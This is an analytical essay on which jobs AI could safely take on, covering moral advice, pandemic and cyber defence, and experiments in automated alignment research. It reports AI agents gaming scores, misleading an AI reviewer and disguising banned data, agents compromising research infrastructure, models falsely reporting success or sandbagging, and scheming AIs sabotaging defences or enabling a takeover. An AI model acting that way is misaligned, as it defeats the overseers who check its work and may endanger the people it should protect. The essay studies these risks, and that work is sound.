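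The researcher Carl Shulman has another proposal, in which developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask that AI about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about checkable questions might not work for moral ones, where the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The proposal also comes too late to help choose jobs for the first transformative systems, because it requires superintelligence.

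Under his real name, Matthew Adelstein, he told Forethought that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. This is almost the opposite of Greenblatt's division of labour. Adelstein fears that people will lock in their present values, and he would rather trust AIs that can reflect carefully on moral questions. Even if he is right about the long run, the models' changeable verdicts in recent tests are a good reason not to give current models that authority.

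Other proposals require much less. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* suggests starting with moderately complex language tasks that existing systems can reliably repeat thousands of times. For example, a model could search a large literature for objections to an argument, and a philosopher could then judge them. Clay and Ontiveros argue that philosophers have some obligation to help develop such tools as well as use them.

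A system that is good at philosophy might also reject the values its developers gave it after reasoning about them. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that starts committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided, and begins to deceive people. A reply to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests dividing the work among several systems. Some would do philosophical research without applying it to themselves, others would use that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and simpler tools would only follow instructions. The reply's author wasn't sure this would avoid the conflict. The planning systems would still have to decide which philosophical results to act on, so they would need the most trust.

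## Arguments for making defence the main job

Some writers would make defence the main job. They want AI to help make the world more resistant to pandemics, cyberattacks and manipulation, so that less depends on any particular AI being aligned. Defence looks like a promising job for an AI that people only partly trust, because they can test an air filter or a vaccine without first agreeing about ethics.

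### From Bostrom to Buterin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but they can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He also counted superintelligence as protective, despite its dangers, because it could shorten the wait for defences against other inventions.

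Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in 2023. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because he wants protection that doesn't give more power to a central authority. In a revised account, *d/acc* (2025), he says defensive technology should keep people safe whether or not good people, or good AIs, are in charge. For example, a mask that works protects its wearer even if the AI that designed it had bad motives.

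The objection Buterin found most compelling was that the world might have half a century's worth of defences to build and only a few years before superintelligence. He responded by adding two ways to slow dangerous AI and gain time to build those defences. The first is legal liability for the harm it causes. The second, which he would want if liability proved too weak, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. He calls both measures temporary, because within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

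### Getting protection in place first

Speeding up a defence helps most when a new weapon and the defence against it would otherwise arrive close together. Suppose that once people can make a new biological weapon, there is a 2% chance each month that somebody uses it, until a complete defence is in place. The risk builds up over the months, just as an AI's chance of error builds up over many actions, so a six-month gap gives an 11% chance of an attack. Bringing the defence forward by three months reduces this to 6%, and bringing it forward by six removes the danger. Bringing it forward by another six months would add only a margin of safety.

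Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that people could speed up the most commercially attractive AI tools by only a few weeks or months, because companies are already working on them, but may be able to speed up neglected tools by many months or even years. They add that when progress is fast, a few months could make a large difference in what AI can do.

This calculation leaves out the time needed to deploy a defence. A weapon becomes dangerous as soon as one group has it, but a defence may need to reach billions of people. People may not receive a vaccine until long after an AI designs it.

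### Where attackers have the advantage

According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the balance between attack and defence, an idea from military studies, compares how much each side must invest to win. If defenders have to spend ten dollars to counter each dollar attackers spend, the balance favours attack. Other definitions compare the damage done or the difficulty of each side's task. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that any single definition would be useful.

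The balance can also change as both sides invest more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that the effect of extra investment varied greatly between military technologies. Missiles, for example, probably favoured attack. A better AI may not be enough to overcome an attacker's advantage. Even a model that predicts protein behaviour very well might not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model.

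*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. Cures take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have none. An attacker on a power grid needs only one overlooked flaw, while its defenders have to find and fix them all. Software that receives frequent updates, such as a web browser, is easier to defend. Buterin is more optimistic about software in general, because developers with a good enough AI could find the flaws before releasing a program. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

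However, the argument about cures doesn't apply to every biological defence. A cure has to match the disease, so its designers may have to wait until they know what the attacker has made. Clean air and good masks work against airborne diseases that nobody has seen before. The balance therefore depends on the kind of defence as well as the field.

### Defending against a pandemic

Buterin developed the biological case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one ending, a misaligned AI releases a dozen engineered diseases that spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, killing almost everyone. Buterin answers that the world would also be building defences by then, and that several modest defences could together provide strong protection.

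He estimates that better air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Telling infected people quickly, so that they stay at home, could reduce it by another factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system in the airways by 1.5. Together that gives

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Without immunity or precautions, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring even measles down to one or fewer. Buterin's full range is 10- to 20-fold, and measles would still spread after a 10-fold reduction.

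His figures also depend on nearly everyone having the protection. If each measure covered only half of the encounters in which the disease could spread, independently of the others, the three factors would fall to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the total reduction would fall from 18-fold to about threefold. That might be just enough to hold back a disease as contagious as the original strain of COVID-19, but not measles.

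AI could help with each part of such a defence, but none of them depends on AI alone.

| Defence | Work AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting new diseases | Spotting unfamiliar genetic sequences, personal advice on exposure | Collecting samples, installing sequencing machines |
| Protective equipment | Design, planning production | Building factories, filling stockpiles |
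| Clean air | Designing filters and lamps, choosing where to put them | Manufacturing, fitting out buildings |
| Vaccines | Finding candidates, analysing results | Human trials, approval, production |

AI may help most with detection. The standard PCR test finds only genetic sequences its designers already know, so it can't pick up an entirely new virus. Sequencing machines can read unknown genetic material, but somebody has to work out which of the many unfamiliar fragments are dangerous. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that people can't simply buy the parts of a deadly virus.

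Equipment production is much harder to speed up. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra gave stockpiles of protective gear and vaccines as a prime example of work to start early, because AI might still be poor at this work when it becomes good at the dangerous things the stockpiles are meant to protect against. Her host, Rob Wiblin, imagined an AI that designs the perfect device and tells people to make 10 billion of them, but can't help with the manufacturing.

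Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This is a fair answer to that scenario, but it helps less if AI can design a disease years before robots can build factories. That order seems more likely, because designing a disease takes much less physical work.

### Wiblin, Cotra and the motive for sabotage

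Wiblin suggested that an AI needs to be less aligned to work on defence than to do alignment research. If people think alignment is extremely hard, he said, asking an AI to solve it seems almost self-contradictory, because they should suspect any answer of being sabotage. He found it easier to see how an AI could help people find countermeasures to a new weapon.

Cotra objected that a misaligned AI would have a reason to sabotage defence too. Wiblin explained that he was thinking partly of people who believe alignment is the easier problem and is on track, and who would therefore trust the AI with everything else. Cotra agreed that the whole plan gets easier for them.

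Wiblin's second version assumes that the AI is already trustworthy, so it can't be used to work out how aligned an AI must be to do defence. His first version is more useful, and it can be tested against Carlsmith's three worries about delegated safety work.

Much defensive work is easier to judge than alignment research. Engineers can release harmless particles into a room and measure how many a filter removes. Health agencies can add harmless but unfamiliar genetic material to samples and see whether a detection system flags it. Alignment researchers have no safe way to run their most important test, which is to give an AI a real chance to take over and see what it does. But some defensive work is hard to judge too. If an AI reports that a city's wastewater contains no dangerous new virus, people can't easily confirm it, and nobody can ethically release an engineered plague to see whether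 a vaccine stops it.

Cotra is right that a scheming AI would have a motive to sabotage defences, though not all of them. It might even want to protect computers and power stations from human terrorists. But many good defences, such as a filter that stops viruses, work against any attacker, including the AI.

Kokotajlo (2025) argued in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could also show off many impressive defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop it. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested checking for this by asking the AI for its 50 best ideas and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, its developers would have reason to be suspicious and could train it not to hold back.

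Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such a gap meant. He compared the AI's developers to the public today, who may want AI companies to adopt better governance but can't agree on whether a company that doesn't is dangerous or merely has different priorities. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that united pressure from the developers would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed that it would if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he expected the company's leaders to trust it. Davidson's test also can't reveal an idea that both the AI and the experts leave out.

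The power an AI could seize varies more within defence than between defence and alignment research. An AI that designs masks needs hardly any access, while one that runs a laboratory full of dangerous viruses may already have the weapon that Cotra worries about. An AI that does alignment research and controls a new model's training falls between these two, and any sabotage could carry over into the next generation of AI. A faulty mask doesn't do that kind of lasting damage, though it can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

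Wiblin's suggestion therefore holds for defences that people can test physically and that an AI can design with little access. Those jobs have a lower minimal target than alignment research, even if the AI has just as much reason to sabotage them. The suggestion doesn't hold for choosing which defences to build or for running the most dangerous laboratories.

### Making a takeover harder

Defence could also reduce how aligned AIs must be to do other jobs. Carlsmith compares what an AI could gain by misbehaving with what it would risk, and a better-protected world lowers the chance of success for every AI, including those that nobody is monitoring. Buterin similarly argues that defences can deter an attack without guaranteeing a human victory, because a high chance that the attack will partly fail may be enough to discourage an AI that already has a comfortable position.

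Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a related conclusion from a less dramatic view of AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning every model or restricting who has one. They want many kinds of defence besides alignment, and call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today". The essay announces their new research organisation, STABL, and presents this as one of its founding beliefs rather than as a measured result. Still, it shows that someone can want AI to work on defence without expecting a superintelligent takeover.

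Buterin admits that his argument depends on several conditions. Local authorities must run their own physical security rather than leave it to the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not persuade people that they don't need defences. Biological defence therefore depends partly on secure computers and on people having reliable information. To keep people well informed, he wants everyone to have a personal AI that helps them resist manipulation. His biological argument also leaves out mosquito-sized drones and "mirror life", life built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

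The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic problem in the same discussion. In the scenario, AIs would produce the defences, and all the best AIs are on the same side. If a defence could block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Buterin's plan needs several independent AIs, but Demski noted that even hundreds of companies might train similar AIs on similar data.

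Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within about three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome. Davidson answered that physical infrastructure takes years to build, so six months may not decide the outcome. This delay helps the defenders only if the attacker also needs a lot of new infrastructure, and an AI that could make a disease in existing laboratories wouldn't.

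These exchanges suggest that defence can make up for some misalignment among AIs that are weaker than the best trustworthy ones. It offers much less protection if the most capable AIs are all misaligned, because people would then need those same AIs to build the defences. Kokotajlo similarly thinks it may be acceptable for less powerful AIs to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones.

### Dual use, delay and money

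Knowledge that helps defenders can also help attackers. A tool that finds flaws in software can help someone exploit them, and a model of how a virus escapes the immune system could help someone design a worse one. Bostrom considered technologies neutral if they help both sides equally, unless responsible countries develop them first. Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a global surveillance system and use it for attack.

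Kokotajlo agrees with this preference where people have a choice, but they often don't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. In biology, working on masks and filters is a safer job for AI than researching dangerous viruses, but it can't fully replace that research, because somebody still has to understand a new disease to make a vaccine for it.

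AI may also gain dangerous skills before it gains the skills needed to defend against them. Wiblin gives the example of a specialised model that becomes very good at creating viruses before any AI understands medicine and society well enough to find countermeasures. Yudkowsky doubts that people will prepare in time even when they could. In 2025 he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions they had developed while using chatbots. He also pointed out that the COVID-19 pandemic hadn't led to massive investment in preventing the next one.

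Cotra's partial reply is that once AI is very good at AI research, people could direct some of that research towards making it better at biodefence. *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* similarly recommends that developers devote a significant share of their AI labour to defence. But AI labour can't replace time spent on trials or construction. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study how to make trials faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations and rethinking how regulators work. Replacing part of a human trial with a simulation would also remove part of the check on the AI's work, so people would need good evidence that the simulation was accurate.

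Even when a defence arrives in time, many people may be unable to afford it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that some large technology companies have begun investing in experimental AI defences, but focuses mainly on organisations that lag behind. Similarly, a rich company may install clean-air systems long before a crowded school does. With infectious disease, this gap also puts protected people at risk, because an outbreak that spreads freely among unprotected people can reach those whose protection is imperfect.

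Buterin would make owners liable if an AI took over their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. A poor hospital might still be unable to afford this, so he also wants public funding for open designs, and has proposed a way for AI to help distribute it. People would regularly judge a small random sample of comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a vaccine. Competing AI models would estimate the rest, and the final allocation would give most weight to the models that best matched the human answers. A model could still match people on the sample and favour the wrong projects elsewhere.

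## Experiments on AI doing alignment research

Most of the published lists put alignment research first because progress on it would make the other jobs safer too. A better way to align AI would apply to the systems that design air filters, repair software and advise governments.

Carlsmith also argues that building an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. He calls such an AI an "alignment MVP", after Leike's minimal viable product. People who could build an aligned superintelligence on their own could therefore also build an alignment MVP and get its help, and people who couldn't might still manage to build the MVP. Even if they can build neither, AI could help gather evidence that alignment is too hard, which would strengthen the case for stopping.

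Critics who want alignment solved first, such as Leahy and colleagues, doubt that the task is much smaller. Part of the disagreement is about what the job includes. An AI that writes test questions and an AI that decides whether its own successor is safe are both doing alignment research, but the second has to be far more trustworthy.

### A ladder from help to deference

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Alignment the AI needs |
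|---|---|---|---|
| Help with pieces | Writes code, generates tests, monitors other models | Choose the direction, combine the evidence | Little, if people check the pieces and limit its access |
| Whole projects under review | Proposes ideas, runs experiments, reports results | Choose the problems, review the results, decide what to use | Honest reporting and real effort to serve the project's purpose, with safeguards in case it is scheming |
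| Deference | Aligns its successors, handles outside dangers, sets strategy | Keep long-run decisions about values | No scheming, and faithful work on problems nobody can check |

Much of the lowest level is "pipeline automation", a term used in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. People design a procedure, such as generating scenarios to test a model, and AI carries it out. The post argues that developers can already automate many such procedures, but that AI was probably not ready to take over research itself when the post was published. It also warns against building a very capable AI and simply telling it to "solve alignment", because nobody would have defined the task or prepared a way to judge the answer.

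Even small tasks involve some judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that an AI testing another model must choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. When AI runs whole projects, it makes many more of these choices. Carlsmith notes that people could evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they see a problem, instead of approving each choice.

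A company could gradually go from reviewing its AI agents' work to deferring to them without ever deciding to. Suppose the agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. Reviewing each task for ten minutes would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. If the company has only a dozen, people may still approve each new model, but they will have little idea whether the work behind it is sound.

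OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's progress in automating its own research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, so they are weak evidence about alignment work in particular. Giving agents access to research systems can also be a risk. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

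### Greenblatt's two requirements

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that AIs people defer to must not be scheming and must do faithful, competent work on vague problems where people can't check the results.

An AI with no hidden aims might still be too unreliable for people to defer to its alignment research. It might have learned to produce research that impresses reviewers, or it might lack the judgement to notice that a whole line of research is misguided. People might catch these problems if they reviewed its work closely, but if they deferred to it, the mistakes could shape every later system.

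Greenblatt doesn't think the first AIs need to be perfect, because they could improve their own alignment and wisdom and pass the improvements on. He hopes they will start in what he calls the "Basin of Good Deference", where AIs are aligned and capable enough to make their successors more aligned and better able to manage the situation.

The improvement matters because small risks add up over generations. If each generation of AI has a 1% chance of producing a badly misaligned successor, the chance of at least one such failure over 20 generations is about 18%. If each generation instead halves the risk for the next, the total stays below 2% however many generations follow.

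Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. People can't check well how an AI does at making later AIs safe to defer to, so they may be unable to tell whether it is in the basin. Greenblatt thinks staying there could take almost no effort or ten times as much as improving capabilities, and lead time limits how much of this work the AIs can do. If the AIs start well, he tentatively gives them an over 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead.

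He would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and AIs no smarter than top human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast. He also expects people to defer on some tasks well before they defer on everything, and would much prefer more time before either happens.

His essay mostly assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately and that the AIs behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. That is a lot to assume, given how often recent models suspect they are being tested. His estimate of over 90% therefore applies only after people have solved much of the hardest part of the problem.

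### Better than the people it replaces

Another proposal, from 2025, is to hand a task from human researchers to an AI when the AI is more capable than they are at everything the task involves and will remain at least as trustworthy as they are until the task is finished.

Developers could test an AI's capability by using it for months and comparing its work with that of their staff, or by removing a year of safety research from its training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Its trustworthiness is harder to establish. Developers could argue that the AI isn't faking good behaviour and will actively preserve its alignment, or that many AIs watching one another would find it hard to misbehave together. They could also reward AIs for exposing misconduct, and have AIs do years' worth of closely supervised research on whether to hand over, until more human research seemed unlikely to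 change the answer.

The AI's task might be to build a safe superintelligence, or only to build and approve one successor more capable than itself. It could also start by advising people on whether to trust it with either task. An AI that wanted power would have an obvious reason to say yes, so people would still need to be able to trust its advice.

Comparing AI with human researchers avoids demanding perfection, since people also make mistakes and seek approval. But people's flaws are more familiar and varied, while thousands of copies of one AI could share a flaw that nobody has seen. Under the proposal, AI should face stricter checks for this reason. An AI that is better than the staff may also not be good enough if the staff would have failed to make the next system safe.

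### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Experiments have so far tested much smaller parts of the job. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a researcher must use those labels to train a stronger model without letting it copy the weak model's mistakes. The score is the share of the gap in performance that the researcher closes:

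(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for judging which of two chat replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people adapted known ones, and they had far more working hours. Even so, two people couldn't have tried as many ideas in a week as the agents did.

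The agents did much better when each started from a different research direction. Otherwise they soon settled on the same few approaches, so adding more copies of one AI doesn't automatically add more points of view.

The results only partly carried over to other settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew.

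The agents also gamed their scores in ways the researchers had not predicted. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, which let them ignore the weak teacher. They ran programs that they were supposed to judge without running. They trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. They worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, 0.97 probably overstates how well their method would do on new data.

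### Repairing ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader experiment with better protection against cheating. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on several tests, then repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. Before the code ran, another AI read it and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.

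The leading method for each fault also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they almost always improved behaviour in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the fault.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people got only one attempt and couldn't revise their method after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. On three faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed a check on the model's general ability, though one might have with a second attempt. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

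The researchers also started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. People may therefore add little by suggesting methods once good tests exist, though this result doesn't show who should build the tests.

All ten reported repair methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The check on general ability would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but not a smaller, still substantial loss.

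Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent repeated the same training to get a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised banned training data or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true rate could be higher, because the study relied on another AI to detect cheating. The agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

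Another test came closer to having AI align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the finished Opus 4.8. The training used only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. People chose the faults and the audit, so this was still a project under review.

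Another version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). This narrower title fits the evidence because an AI can't improve its score on a fault that nobody knows how to measure, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### When the score stops helping

The research organisation Arcadia Impact gave teams of four to six Claude agents messier problems and described three cases in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In one, the agents taught a model made-up concepts. Their scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its work to copy a rival's, and another had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping for a lucky score.

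In another case, agents tried to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. The scoring was too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost at once. They then invented harder tests and used them to find a better method, apparently working on the problem itself once they could no longer raise their score. Arcadia Impact considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went much the same way.

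The last task was to collect evidence and write an essay, which another AI graded. After about 150 submissions the essay had hardly changed, because the agents had discovered that the grades varied at random and kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers asked them to return to real research, but this had little effect. In a repeat run without such requests, one agent turned to real research after a restart, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The task specified which conclusion to argue for, which may have encouraged this behaviour, and three cases are too few to show how common it is.

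Telling an agent what really matters may not stop it from optimizing a stand-in. One reader of Arcadia Impact's post had told Claude that only performance on unseen images would count. Claude still spent its last 13 submissions rerunning almost the same program with different random numbers to improve the stand-in score.

The agents also described their work in stranger language as the runs went on, which made the work harder to review. The same reader suggested having each agent write instructions for a second agent to follow, and scoring only what the second agent produces. The instructions would then have to be clear, and a person could read them too.

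### Speed on problems with a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of what researchers call taste, which is the skill of choosing good problems, designing useful experiments and drawing the right conclusions. It does not test the choice of problem. One of its eight AI development tasks is to make a model resist hostile prompts, but others are to improve language models in general, so the skills it measures could speed up the development of dangerous systems as well as safety research.

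The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. This keeps programming skill from deciding the result. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same rules, and took the best attempt at each task as their baseline. They then calculated

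computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's result is 2. The table compares this with the quality of the final result, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's.

| Researcher | Efficiency | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
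| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Best human attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task hardly changes the figure. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

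The quality of the final results has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level quickly but ended only slightly above it. Its speed could still be very valuable when time is short, but the small margin is weak evidence that AI will find solutions people would have missed. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a wholly new component. The human experts didn't produce any either, so the tasks may simply reward skilful use of known ideas.

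None of the four newest models gamed the scores of their final solutions, while some weaker models did so at rates as high as 10%. Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the tasks and instructions to discourage cheating, so the newest models may still cheat in settings with fewer safeguards. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the drop is a reason to expect less from AI on research where nobody can supply a clear measure of success.

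### Choosing the problem

AI does worse on tests of choosing research problems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. The researchers could be wrong about which project they would learn more from, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than good judgement itself.

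*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This method doesn't count good ideas that nobody else pursued. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

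These tests cover different fields and use different standards, but they all suggest that AI is better at investigating a question than at choosing one. At the middle level of the ladder, people can compensate by choosing the problems themselves. At the top level they would no longer do this, so a poor choice could lead AI to run thousands of sound experiments on a danger that hardly matters.

### Honesty and judgement without a check

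Most of these experiments had a score or an examiner, so they are weak evidence of how AI would behave without one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites results from older models on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The paper also cites research from 2025 in which automated researchers could subtly hold back their ability, so good results on scored work don't rule out sabotage.

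Even honest AIs would have to combine all their findings into a judgement about whether the next model is safe. Suppose they write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the next model isn't scheming than if it is. If people initially thought scheming was 50% likely, and the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, which means the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

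Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make all the results worthless, and the results themselves give no clue about whether it is. The chance of scheming is then about

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about fifty times as high, even though none of the papers contains an experimental mistake. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions like this, and writing more papers wouldn't help if they all relied on the same theory.

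The four researchers suggest testing this kind of judgement on finished research projects that are too recent for a model to have learned about. They also suggest having one team tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Either test would give better evidence about the upper levels of the ladder than another high score on a known fault. But both tests need people who already know the right answer, and people would begin deferring to AI on questions where nobody knows it.

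## Defensive cybersecurity in deployed systems

In computer security, people can often check an AI's answer without already knowing it. If an AI claims that a stranger could take over a web server, it can supply an exploit, a program that carries out the attack, for an engineer to run on a spare machine. Companies have also used AI more widely for this job than for the other protective jobs on the published lists, so there is a large record of its use outside the laboratory.

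The job has several steps, which need very different amounts of trust.

| Step | Access the AI needs | How people can check the work | What a treacherous AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A copy of the program | Run the exploit on a spare machine | Keep a flaw to itself, or leak it |
| Reporting flaws | A private channel to the program's maintainers | Reproduce each flaw before passing it on | Bury an urgent report among trivial ones |
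| Writing patches | A copy of the program and its tests | Tests, fresh attacks, expert review | Plant a new flaw |
| Installing patches | Permission to change live systems | Try the patch on a few machines first | Shut systems down, or install something else |
| Watching live networks | Traffic and logs, often with power to block users | Rehearsed attacks, review after the event | Ignore an intruder, or lock out the defenders |
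| Guarding the computers that hold AI models | The controls and logs that protect the models | Separate monitors, physical limits | Let a model escape and erase the evidence |

An AI system can find flaws and write patches with only a copy of the software, but to install patches and defend a live network, it needs control over machines that people depend on.

### A contest with known answers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final of this AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code, based on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% found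 and 25% patched at the semi-final a year earlier. Each task cost about $152, and a patch took 45 minutes on average.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for real flaws. These are combined totals, so any single system probably did less well. AI has improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But the contestants didn't have to get busy volunteers to accept their patches or millions of people to install them.

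### Project Glasswing

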